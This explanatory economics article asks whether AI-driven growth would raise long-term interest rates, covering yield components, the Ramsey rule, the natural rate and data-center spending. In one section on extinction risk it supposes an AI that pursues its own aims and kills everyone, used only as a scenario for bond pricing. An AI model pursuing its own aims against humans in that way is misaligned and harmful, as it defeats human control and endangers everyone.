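# Would faster growth from AI raise long-term interest rates even if technology holds prices down?

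## What a long-term interest rate is made of

A long-term interest rate is the yearly cost of borrowing for many years, usually ten or more. Government bond rates are the reference for most others, and in the United States the usual reference is the rate on the ten-year Treasury bond. AI could push long-term rates in either direction. If it makes the economy grow much faster, standard theory implies higher rates, because firms will want to invest more and households that expect to be richer will save less. But AI may also lower inflation by making many things cheaper to produce, and low inflation usually goes with low interest rates.

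The answer matters to anyone who owes or lends money. The US government owes about $40 trillion, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026), so one extra percentage point of interest would cost it about $400 billion a year once it had refinanced the whole debt. Mortgage rates and company borrowing costs tend to follow the ten-year yield. Higher yields benefit savers who buy new bonds but hurt those who already hold bonds, because the price of a bond with fixed payments falls when newer ones pay more.

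### Returns in money and returns in goods

An ordinary Treasury bond pays fixed sums of dollars. Its nominal yield is the yearly return, in dollars, to an investor who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. How much those dollars will buy depends on inflation. If the nominal yield is 5% and inflation is 2%, the investor's purchasing power grows by about 3% a year. The real interest rate is the nominal yield minus expected inflation.

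Nobody can observe the real rate on most loans, because nobody can observe expected inflation. Inflation-linked bonds, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), avoid this problem. According to the notes to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026*, the principal rises with the consumer price index and shrinks if prices fall, and at maturity the Treasury pays the adjusted or the original principal, whichever is greater. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real rate.

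Breakeven inflation is the gap between a nominal Treasury yield and the TIPS yield of the same maturity. It is the inflation rate at which the two bonds would do equally well. The TIPS holder does better if actual inflation is higher (Federal Reserve, *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation*), and the holder of the nominal bond does better if it is lower. On December 2, 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.07% and the ten-year TIPS yield was 2.91% (Federal Reserve, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates*, 2026), so breakeven inflation was 2.16%.

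Those figures are high by the standards of the past year. The ten-year nominal yield climbed from the low 4% range earlier in 2026 to 5.29% by early October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). The ten-year TIPS yield rose from an average of 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the monthly series in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. *Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* passage that attributes the rise since the start of the summer to improving growth, new inflationary pressures and worry about the government's finances. In the newspaper's October survey, economists' forecasts for December 2027 ranged from 3.95% to 5.63%.

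### The three components

To tell such explanations apart, economists split the yield further. An investor with money to put away for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or can lend for a very short time and keep renewing the loan. If investors cared only about the average return, the bond would have to pay what they expected the series of short loans to pay. But the price of a ten-year bond can fall a long way before it matures, and most holders want something extra for bearing that risk. The extra is the term premium. Each future short rate, moreover, consists of a real part and an allowance for inflation, which gives:

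nominal long yield = average expected real short rate + average expected inflation + term premium

*Tips from TIPS* (Kim, Walsh and Wei, 2019), a note on the model that Federal Reserve staff use to break down yields, divides the term premium into a real term premium, for the risk that real rates will change, and an inflation risk premium, for the risk that inflation will change. In the 1970s and 1980s, investors feared high inflation together with weak growth. Ordinary bonds would lose value when the economy was already doing badly, so investors demanded a higher yield to hold them. In later decades, they worried more about low inflation together with weak growth. Bonds with fixed payments do well in that case, so investors accept a lower yield in return for the insurance, which can make the inflation risk premium negative.

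Only the total is visible in the market. For the parts one needs a model, and the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* supplies one set of estimates. On November 19, 2026, it divided a ten-year yield of 5.04% into an average expected short rate of 3.72% and a term premium of 1.31%. (The missing hundredth is rounding.) The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) can then split the short rate. Its forecasters expect consumer price inflation to average 2.30% a year from 2026 to 2035, which leaves about 1.4% for the real short rate. In round numbers:

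5.0% = 1.4% (real short rate) + 2.3% (inflation) + 1.3% (term premium)

This sum is only approximate. The survey's average includes an expected 3.6% for 2026, a year that is nearly over, and the other nine years average about 2.2%. The term premium is even less certain. FRED's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond*, which comes from a different model, was only 0.65% in late April 2026, while the San Francisco model's estimate was 1.11% in November 2025 and 1.31% in November 2026. A lower term premium implies an equally higher expected short rate, so the real short rate investors expect could as easily be 2% as 1.4%.

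TIPS yields don't isolate expected real short rates either. The TIPS yield of 2.91% is about twice the 1.4% just worked out because it also includes the real term premium and what Kim and colleagues call a liquidity premium, which compensates investors for TIPS being harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries. TIPS yields can therefore rise even if nobody expects higher real short rates. Breakeven inflation isn't a clean measure of expected inflation, because it equals expected inflation plus the inflation risk premium minus the liquidity premium. Kim and colleagues found that even the breakeven rate for five to ten years ahead tends to fall in weeks when investors become fearful, partly because they rush into ordinary Treasuries.

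### The short rate, the long yield and the natural rate

The central bank sets only one of these rates directly. The Federal Reserve steers the rate on overnight loans between banks, and in November it was holding that rate between 3.75% and 4.00%, according to EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Fed President Paulson Backs Further Gradual Tightening* (2026). Trading among investors determines the ten-year yield, which is more than a percentage point higher. The Fed influences that yield mainly through what investors expect it to do later. Even this influence is limited. In *The Long and Short of U.S. Treasury*, Liu, Pan and Peng (2025) separated the part of yields driven by policy from the part driven by the market, and found that surprises in monetary policy moved the policy-driven part strongly but had fairly little effect on the market-driven part.

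Over ten years, the Fed has limited freedom to choose even the short rate. If it holds the real short rate too low, spending outruns what the economy can produce and inflation rises until the Fed has to reverse course. If it holds the rate too high, it causes a slump. The natural rate, or r*, lies between the two. It is the real short rate that would hold once temporary shocks had faded, with output at potential and inflation stable. It is also the rate at which the amount households want to save matches the amount firms and governments want to borrow. Nobody can measure it directly, but it anchors expectations about short rates in the distant future. For example, in the San Francisco estimates the expected short rate averages 4.48% over the next two years and 3.72% over the next ten, which implies about 3.5% for the last eight. After inflation that is roughly 1.3%, not far from the New York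 Fed model's estimate of 1.65% for the natural rate in the second quarter of 2026, as Reuters reported.

If AI raises long-term real rates permanently, it will therefore do so largely by raising the natural rate. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r*?*, estimates that the natural rate in advanced economies fell from more than 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2%. The paper attributes the fall mainly to longer lives, which make people save more for retirement, and to slow productivity growth, which gives firms less reason to invest. Most estimates for the United States began to rise around 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, subtract professional forecasts of inflation from forecasts of the short-term rate five to ten years ahead. The resulting measure fell by just over 2 percentage points between 2007 and 2020 and had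 regained about 1 point by 2025. Policymakers' projections and estimates from bond prices follow a similar path. Long-term TIPS yields rose much more, from an average of -0.31% in 2021 to 2.45% in 2025 in FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, but they include the premiums described above. Rachel's estimate is mostly below what markets expect, and the cause of the rise since 2020 remains in dispute.

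### Lower inflation and higher real rates together

The Fisher relation, named for the economist Irving Fisher, links the real rate to the nominal one by the formula (1 + nominal rate) = (1 + real rate) × (1 + expected inflation). When rates are low, the nominal rate is about equal to the real rate plus expected inflation. At December's yields, the error in this approximation is about 0.06 percentage points. The term premium is added to this sum.

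AI could both lower inflation and raise real rates, because expected inflation and the expected real short rate are separate terms in the sum. Federal Reserve officials who disagree about AI and interest rates are partly disagreeing about which term will move. With the round numbers above, the ten-year yield starts at 5.0%. If AI raises the expected real short rate by 1 point, cheaper production lowers expected inflation by half a point, and the term premium doesn't change, the yield rises to 5.5%. If expected inflation falls by 1.5 points instead, the yield falls to 4.5%. The 1-point rise in the real rate is about what Rachel thinks an AI productivity boom might add to the natural rate over five years.

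In the second case, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms even though the nominal yield falls. With inflation at 0.8%, a borrower who pays 4.5% gives up 3.7% a year in purchasing power, compared with 2.7% before. The nominal yield falls only when inflation drops by more than the real rate rises. Drawing on the 1990s, Klein (2026) tentatively suggests in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real rates might have to rise by more than inflation compensation falls, which would raise the nominal yield. It is also far from certain that cheaper production would lower inflation much, because a central bank with an inflation target can offset the effect.

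### A higher level or faster growth

AI could raise productivity in two ways that have different consequences for interest rates. Suppose output per hour normally grows by 2% a year. AI might raise it by an extra 10% over a decade as firms adopt the technology, after which growth returns to 2%. Or AI might raise the growth rate to 3% permanently. After ten years, output per hour is about 10% higher in both cases than it would have been without AI. After thirty years, it is still 10% higher in the first case but 34% higher in the second.

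Real rates depend on future growth (the usual formula, the Ramsey rule, ties them to the expected growth of consumption). In the first economy, faster growth pushes rates up only while the gains are arriving. The yield on a ten-year bond issued at the start would rise by the full amount, the yield on a thirty-year bond by about a third as much, and the yield on a bond issued after the decade not at all. In the second economy, the effect does not fade. Similarly, a one-time fall in production costs can lower inflation only while costs are falling. After that, prices are lower than they would have been, but they need not rise any more slowly.

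It is too early to tell from the data which of these cases, if either, is under way. American output per hour grew by about 2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, which Klein notes is only slightly above the trend from 2004 to 2019. For now, any effect of AI-driven growth on long-term yields must come mostly from expectations and from what firms are already spending on data centers.

### What has to be added up

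The change in the nominal long-term yield is the sum of the changes in the expected real short rate, expected inflation and the term premium. AI could raise the real short rate by increasing demand for capital and by making people feel richer, and so less inclined to save. Greater uncertainty about the future, or gains that go mostly to people who save a lot, could lower it. Expected inflation depends on how far production costs fall, whether spending on AI outpaces the extra output, and how the central bank responds to either. The term premium depends on how much debt the government has to sell and how risky investors think long-term bonds are, and faster growth could change both.

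## Why people who expect to be richer save less

Economists have worked out AI's effect on saving more fully than any other way it could move the expected real short rate. A medical student who will soon earn a doctor's salary has little reason to save and good reason to borrow, because people prefer to keep their spending even over time. Economists call this consumption smoothing. If a whole country expects its income to jump, most people are in the student's position, but they can't all borrow at once because every loan needs a lender. The interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, quantifies this effect.

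### From one household's choice to a formula

Suppose a household is deciding whether to put one more dollar into a safe one-year bond. All amounts are adjusted for inflation, so the interest rate r is a real rate. If the household saves the dollar, it gives up the satisfaction of spending it now. Economists call this satisfaction utility, and they call the extra utility from one more dollar of spending marginal utility. Marginal utility falls as spending grows. A household that spends $200,000 a year will hardly notice an extra dollar that one living on $20,000 would put towards food or rent.

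Next year the bond pays back 1 + r dollars. Each of them brings next year's marginal utility, which the household marks down because it would rather enjoy things sooner. The markdown, ρ (rho), measures impatience: at ρ = 1%, utility a year away counts for about 1% less than utility today. If the payoff from saving another dollar is greater than the cost, the household should save more, and if it is smaller, the household should save less. It has no reason to change its plans when the two are equal:

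marginal utility now = (1 + r) × marginal utility next year ÷ (1 + ρ)

This condition is known as the Euler equation. To get an interest rate out of it, one has to know how quickly marginal utility falls. The usual assumption is that each 1% rise in consumption lowers it by about θ percent (theta), for rich and poor alike. At θ = 1, doubling a household's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and at θ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter. If consumption grows at the rate g, next year's marginal utility equals this year's divided by (1 + g)^θ, and the condition becomes:

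1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

When the rates are small, this is very nearly r = ρ + θg, which is the Ramsey rule.

Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year, so g is 2%. With θ = 1, an extra dollar will be worth 2% less to the household next year, and impatience lowers its value by another 1%, so the household will lend only for a return of about 3%. If it expects to spend $65,000 next year, it will want a return of about 31%.

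A single household takes the interest rate as given and adjusts its spending. The whole economy can't do that so easily, because people can't consume goods that haven't been produced yet. If everyone tries to spend more now, the rate rises until they want no more than the economy can supply. The rate need not rise all the way at once, because when people save less, firms invest less, which leaves more of today's output for consumption.

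### How much the rate would rise

The answer depends heavily on θ, and economists don't agree on its value. θ is the reciprocal of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how much faster households let their spending grow when the real interest rate rises by one percentage point. According to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), economists usually choose an elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5. That paper sets θ to 1 in its main example, while *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses 2 in its calculations.

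With ρ at 1%, the rule gives these real rates:

| Yearly growth of consumption per person | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 4% | 7% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

(The short formula is rough at 30% growth. The exact one gives 15%, 31% and 71%.)

The differences between the rows are more reliable than the levels, because the rule leaves out other influences on saving, such as uncertainty. With θ = 5, even ordinary growth of 2% would imply a real rate of 11%, so a value that high is plausible only if some other strong force holds rates down.

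If growth goes from 2% to 3%, the real rate rises by between half a point and 2 points. That matters to a borrower, but bond yields move by similar amounts for many reasons. The ten-year TIPS yield rose by 0.6 points between May and September 2026 alone. Growth of 5% would add 3 points at θ = 1 and take the ten-year TIPS yield from about 2.9% to about 6%, which is still below Rachel's estimate of the natural rate in the early 1980s. The yield would climb well past that estimate only with θ near 2. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin calls 5% growth astounding but thinks it would be hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates have already risen by 3 points or more since the depths of the pandemic, which he thinks is probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. But with growth of 30%, even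 the lowest θ in the table gives a rate more than twice as high as Rachel's estimate for the early 1980s.

Nominal yields would rise too unless inflation fell a long way. Expected inflation is now about 2.3%, so prices would have to fall by 0.7% a year to offset a 3-point rise in the real rate, and by about 20% a year to offset a 28-point rise.

The rule describes the long run. Over a year or two, higher real rates often go with slower growth, because people cut their spending when a central bank sets the real rate above its natural level. Chow and his co-authors therefore apply the rule only to long-term rates, because over longer periods prices and wages have time to adjust and growth drives the rate.

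### Explosive growth and extinction

Chow and colleagues apply the rule to two extreme outcomes. In one, AI serves human purposes and makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual pace. In the other, AI pursues its own aims and kills everyone. People who expect either outcome have less reason to save, so both expectations should raise real interest rates.

Expected growth raises the real rate through g, as above, and extinction risk raises it through ρ. A household that may not exist next year discounts next year's utility for that chance as well as for impatience, so a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about 2 percentage points to the real rate, whatever θ is. People who face an ordinary risk of death might still save for their children, but extinction removes that motive too. Andrews and Farboodi point out that unlimited plenty would affect bonds in exactly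 the same way as extinction. In both cases, owning a bond would no longer matter to anyone after a certain date, so a bond that matures after that date is worth nothing to its holder today.

Chow and his co-authors look at bonds rather than shares because real interest rates should rise whether investors expect extinction or faster growth, although the rise wouldn't show which one they expect. Extinction would make shares worthless and faster growth might make them more valuable, so we can't tell from a share price which outcome investors expect, or whether they expect either.

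The latest version of their paper dates from June 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch likewise summarise it as arguing that rapid growth and existential risk would each raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing. Andrews and Farboodi add that the paper allows for uncertainty about future consumption, which makes people save more and so pushes rates down.

The derivation above assumed a household that lives forever and faces no risks of its own. Faster growth also raises the interest rate in an overlapping-generations model, where people work when young, live off their savings when old, and care nothing for those who come after them. The simplest version has two periods of life and θ = 1, and gives r = ρ + g + a constant that depends on population growth and capital's share of income, so an extra point of growth still adds a point to the rate. Each generation's savings have to equip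 a more productive generation of workers, so faster productivity growth makes capital scarcer relative to what those workers could do with it, which raises its return.

Models with uninsured income risk add the fact that people can lose their jobs and can't buy full insurance against it. They save more as a result, which lowers the interest rate. But in the benchmark case, which Chow and his co-authors take from the economist Iván Werning, it lowers the rate by a fixed amount at every growth rate and leaves the effect of growth alone:

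r = ρ + θg − an allowance for the income risk of whoever is keenest to save

The benchmark holds only if people's individual risks are unrelated to how the whole economy is doing. If AI makes jobs less secure while speeding up growth, the allowance for risk also grows and could offset some or all of the rise in interest rates. When risk varies with total output, higher future consumption still raises the rate, other things equal, but how much depends on how closely the keenest saver's income follows everyone else's.

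### What low long-term rates can rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also use interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They first published this argument as an essay in January 2023, when real rates on bonds of 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that those rates would have been high if investors had expected either extreme outcome within that time. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

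Rates are higher now. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on March 31, 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years, but he still concluded that markets did not seem to predict explosive growth "with any strong degree of confidence".

The qualification about confidence matters a great deal, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose θ is 1, ρ is 1%, and consumption will grow by 2% a year for twenty years. After that, it either carries on at 2% or grows by 30% a year for a decade. The 30-year real rate then depends on the chance investors give to the explosion:

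| Chance of explosive growth after year 20 | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A change of a third of a percentage point would be impossible to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements. The effect is so small because investors value a bond mainly for what it will pay if growth stays slow, when they will need the money. A small chance that they won't need it lowers the price only a little. A small chance of extinction has almost the same effect. In a 2022 survey that Chow and his co-authors cite, the median machine-learning researcher who answered put the chance that human-level AI leads to extinction, or to a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%. If investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the 30-year rate would be about a third of a point higher. If they saw the same chance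 within ten years, the ten-year rate would be about 1 point higher. Today's long-term rates are therefore good evidence that the investors who hold most of the money do not think explosive growth is both nearly certain and close, but these rates are quite compatible with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

Halperin accepts that the argument addresses a narrow set of views. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economist Andrey Fradkin objected that it leaves out everything between utopia and doom, including futures so uncertain that people would save as a precaution and futures in which a few people hold all the gains. Halperin replied that the paper was meant for people who did expect one of the two extremes and were moving many billions of dollars because of it. He offers it as a sanity check on their views, especially the very shortest forecasts.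 A 30-year real rate above 10% would convince him that growth was about to go "bananas". He would also look at rates for several maturities, since each rate reflects expected growth up to its maturity date.

### A race to own wealth before automation

In the explanations so far, real rates rise because people save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes how real rates could rise while people save far more.

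In Maresca's model, transformative AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Wages then go to whoever controls the AI workers, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owned on that day. A parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly capital affects the share. At λ = 0, everyone gets an equal share, which amounts to leaving people their wages. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. Households don't know when AI will arrive, but they have beliefs about the date, which Maresca took from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users gave more weight to an early arrival.

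Owning capital before that day therefore pays twice. It earns the normal return, and it is a claim on a share of future wages. Bonds in the model earn interest and give no such claim, so people will hold them only if they pay extra. Maresca calls the extra the strategic premium. It is larger when AI is more likely to arrive soon, when λ is higher and when the wages at stake are worth more, and it vanishes if λ is zero. In the first year after households form their beliefs, real interest rates are as follows:

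| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Shares in proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Shares tilted heavily to the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Consumption smoothing alone (top row) raises the 30-year rate, because AI will probably have arrived by then, but barely changes the one-year rate. The race raises the one-year rate to between 10% and 16%, years before any extra growth occurs. Even a mild race produces most of this increase.

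Without a race for shares of AI labour, households consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down their capital, because they expect to be rich. With the race, they start by saving about 80% of output. Capital accumulates and its normal return falls, but the interest rate on bonds stays high. Because all the households are alike and save the same amount, they end up with equal shares of AI labour, and none gains an advantage from the consumption it gave up.

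No country will save 80% of its output, and Maresca concedes that the figure is extreme. A more serious weakness is that bonds carry a premium only because they don't count as wealth when AI labour is shared out. If they counted as much as capital does, their return would match the return on capital, and the rush to save would push both down. Maresca leaves open whether the rich would win control through markets or through politics, but a large holding of Treasury bonds would presumably help in either case. The rush to save could therefore lower Treasury yields as easily as raise them.

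### Whose consumption grows, and what growth consists of

The g in the Ramsey rule is the growth in consumption that the people who price safe bonds expect for themselves, though it is often read as the growth of the whole economy. Suppose consumption grows by 5% a year on average, but most of the gains go to people who own shares in AI companies, while the households that buy bonds live mainly on wages and expect their own consumption to grow by 1%. With θ = 1, the rule then gives a real rate of 2%, rather than the 6% that average growth would give. Maresca has since built a model along these lines, in which the safe rate drops to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

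The effect on rates also depends on who expects the growth. In Halperin's view, asset prices reflect roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a belief common in San Francisco moves bond yields only in proportion to the wealth of the people who hold it. Most households have probably never considered how AI will change their income in 2045. Expected growth would have no effect on rates if nobody looked ahead, but Chow and his co-authors argue that it is enough for investors to do so, even if ordinary consumers don't, because investors who foresee high rates later won't lock their money into long bonds at low yields now. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr did point to households, saying that saving could fall as people came to expect higher lifetime earnings. The year before, he had modestly raised his estimate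 of the natural rate because of higher productivity.

A different objection is that growth can mean better goods as well as more of the same ones. Nicholas Decker makes it in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, that is sometimes credited to Cowen. If televisions cost the same next year but are much better, a dollar will buy more enjoyment then than now, so people have a reason to put off spending. In that case, Decker argues, falling interest rates and high saving could be signs that very capable AI is coming.

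Decker is right that this can happen, though the Ramsey rule already covers part of the case. Better goods make each future dollar go further, which favours saving. They also leave people better supplied, so an extra dollar matters less, which favours spending now. If better quality is equivalent to more quantity, the two effects cancel when θ = 1. Interest rates measured at shop prices, with no adjustment for quality, fall if θ is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. To the extent that the consumer price index counts better quality as a price cut, the improvement shows up in measured growth and in the measured real rate, and the rule applies as usual. The rule is harder to apply when goods are entirely new, or when people care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours', because people can then keep wanting more however much they already have.

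Cowen has predicted that AI will raise real interest rates for a considerable time, perhaps several decades. He bases this mainly on the enormous sums he expects firms to want for chips, power stations and buildings, rather than on how much households want to save.

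## How AI investment competes for savings

Savings have to fund the chips, power stations and buildings Cowen has in mind, because workers and materials used to build a data center can't also produce things for people to consume. If firms want to invest more than people want to save, the real interest rate rises. Some households then save more, and some firms and home buyers drop their plans, until saving and investment match again.

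### What one more machine earns

A firm gains from buying another machine if the extra output covers the interest on the purchase price and the value the machine loses over the year. Economists call the yearly output from one more dollar of capital its marginal product (MPK). Each new machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same, so firms keep investing until

MPK = r + δ

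where r is the real interest rate and δ (delta) is depreciation, the share of its value that capital loses in a year. In the standard textbook economy, output is Y = K^α × (zL)^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, z is productivity and α (alpha) is capital's share of income, usually about a third. The marginal product is then α × Y/K.

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output, earns a third of output, and loses 7% of its value a year. Its marginal product is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%, which leaves a real interest rate of 4.1% after depreciation. Now suppose AI lets the same workers and machines produce 10% more. The marginal product rises to 12.2%, so firms gain from borrowing at any rate below 5.2%. They want to borrow more at 4.1%, but the country has no more savings than before, so they bid the rate up.

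If the productivity gain happens only once, the rate comes down again. Each year's investment adds to the stock of capital, and when the stock has grown by about 15%, its marginal product falls back to 11.1%. The rate stays high only if productivity keeps growing faster than before, so that capital never catches up.

The effect of investment on interest rates also depends on how people save. The Ramsey rule assumes that households live forever and, in the long run, will supply any amount of capital at a rate of ρ + θg. Firms' demand then determines how much capital the country has but doesn't affect the rate, which depends only on growth. Real people save largely for retirement and won't save much more unless firms offer a higher rate, so greater demand for capital can raise the rate even if growth stays the same.

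### How much AI firms are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. That is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

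Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add the software company Oracle and compare the five firms with the American economy:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

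These shares of GDP are rough, because the firms also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices. But even the 2026 figure is well above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5% of GDP. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will total $7.6 trillion over five years. He thinks this spending helps explain why stock prices and bond yields have risen together.

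The largest firms can pay for much of this from their profits, but they increasingly rely on outside funding. In February 2026 Oracle, which had annual revenue of about $67 billion, announced plans to raise $50 billion for the next year's construction. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun, which resemble debt, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Investment funded from profits can also push up interest rates, because a firm that spends its own cash on chips can no longer put that cash into Treasury bills or pay it to shareholders, who would have lent or invested some of it elsewhere.

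### Why total investment has not risen

Despite this spending, private investment in the United States has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Spending on computers and similar equipment has jumped, but housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk as a share of GDP. Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the bank, says that one would expect a country with such a good investment opportunity to invest more in total, but that Americans have not.

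The bank's article gives two reasons for the fall in construction. Interest rates are high because the Federal Reserve is still fighting inflation, and high rates hurt housing in particular. Data centers have also driven up the cost of building and may have drawn money away from homes.

Depreciation helps explain why housing investment falls first. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return on it, so it has to earn 40% a year. For ordinary capital, they assume 7% depreciation and a 5% return, so it has to earn 12%. If the interest rate rises by 1 percentage point, AI equipment has to earn 41% and ordinary capital 13%. In the textbook economy above, firms would then want about 4% less AI equipment but 11% less ordinary capital. Houses last longer than most machines, so home building should be even more sensitive to interest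 rates.

McKay's evidence shows that total savings going into private investment have not grown to pay for the data centers, but the data centers could still have raised interest rates. If savers hardly respond to higher rates, a surge in demand from one industry will raise rates and crowd out other borrowers while the total stays flat. If the Fed's fight against inflation is what weakened housing, then AI firms have used savings that would otherwise have gone unused, and rates would have been lower without their borrowing. Either way, AI makes rates somewhat higher than they would have been, but we can't tell by how much from a flat total.

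Cristina Arellano, another economist at the Minneapolis Fed, gives a different reason to expect a modest effect. Technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and in the Ramsey rule the natural rate depends on consumption growth. If both the output and the consumption of technology grew 10 points faster each year while everything else grew as before, total output would grow 1.5 points faster, but total consumption only 0.7 points faster. With θ = 1, the natural rate would rise by 0.7 points.

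Arellano still thinks AI raises the natural rate in the short and medium run. Her argument is also weaker for long-term yields than for short rates, because firms build data centers to sell services later. If they succeed, consumption will grow faster once those services arrive, and a thirty-year yield should already reflect that growth.

### The wealth people want and the assets they can buy

Even $755 billion is small beside the wealth Americans already hold, which was worth 637% of GDP in 2024 (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025). *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, the source of that figure, analyses the whole stock of wealth instead of each year's saving. Rachel does the same for the advanced economies together. In this approach, the natural rate is the interest rate at which the wealth that households and foreigners want to hold equals the value of the assets available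 to them. Those assets are physical capital, government bonds and claims on companies' future profits.

In both accounts, rates fell because people wanted more wealth and the supply of assets did not keep up. Auclert and colleagues estimate that, at unchanged interest rates, people would have wanted to hold an extra 390% of GDP in American assets by 2024, compared with 1950. The supply grew by only 30%. Demand rose as the population aged, because older people own more assets. Income also shifted to the rich, who save more of it, and foreigners bought more American assets. Slower productivity growth lowered the rate by about 1.25 percentage points by raising desired wealth and reducing the value of future profits. The corresponding figure for Rachel's model is 2.15 points between 1970 and 2050, according to the slides in Auclert (2025), *Discussion of “What next for r\*?”*.

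Faster growth from AI would work in reverse. Auclert and colleagues give a formula for the effect of any such shift:

change in the rate = (% rise in available assets − % rise in desired wealth) ÷ 27.7

They estimate that a 1-percentage-point rise in the interest rate cuts the value of available assets by about 20% and raises desired wealth by about 7.6%, which closes a 27.7% gap between the two.

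The formula gives a small effect for the data centers themselves. The five firms' spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2.45 trillion, or about 8% of a year's GDP. If all of it adds to the supply of assets, with nothing subtracted for wear, the supply rises by 1.3% and the interest rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Goldman's $7.6 trillion would add about 0.14 points. The effect could be larger in the short run, before savers have adjusted. Auclert and colleagues note that other estimates of how rates respond to government debt are up to about seven times theirs. With the highest of those estimates, the spending through 2027 would add about 0.3 points.

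Company profits could matter more. If investors valued future AI profits at an extra 100% of GDP, the same formula implies that the interest rate would rise by nearly 0.6 percentage points, because savers would need a higher return to hold all the extra share value. Since 1950, higher profit margins and rents have kept the rate about 1.2 points higher than it would otherwise be.

Faster growth also reduces the wealth people want to hold relative to GDP, because it makes young workers richer compared with the retired, who own much of the wealth. An extra percentage point of productivity growth lowers desired wealth by about 14%, which raises the interest rate by half a point. This assumes that each generation earns more than the last but that nobody's own pay rises any faster over a career. If people expect their own pay to rise faster, they have the same reason as the medical student to save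 less. Auclert and colleagues calculate that this could more than quadruple the effect on desired wealth, which would raise the rate by more than 2 points instead of half a point. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary workers expect AI to raise their own future earnings.

Growth also drives most of the 1-point rise that Rachel expects from an AI boom. In that scenario, productivity grows 0.75 points faster for ten years and 0.25 points faster after that. Companies' prices rise by 2 percentage points relative to their costs, and labour's share of income falls by up to 1.1 points. Rachel uses a θ of 2, so the Ramsey rule alone would add 1.5 points in the first decade and half a point later. People in the model notice changes only as they happen, so the natural rate climbs over several years. Actual bond investors may see the growth coming and push yields up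 sooner.

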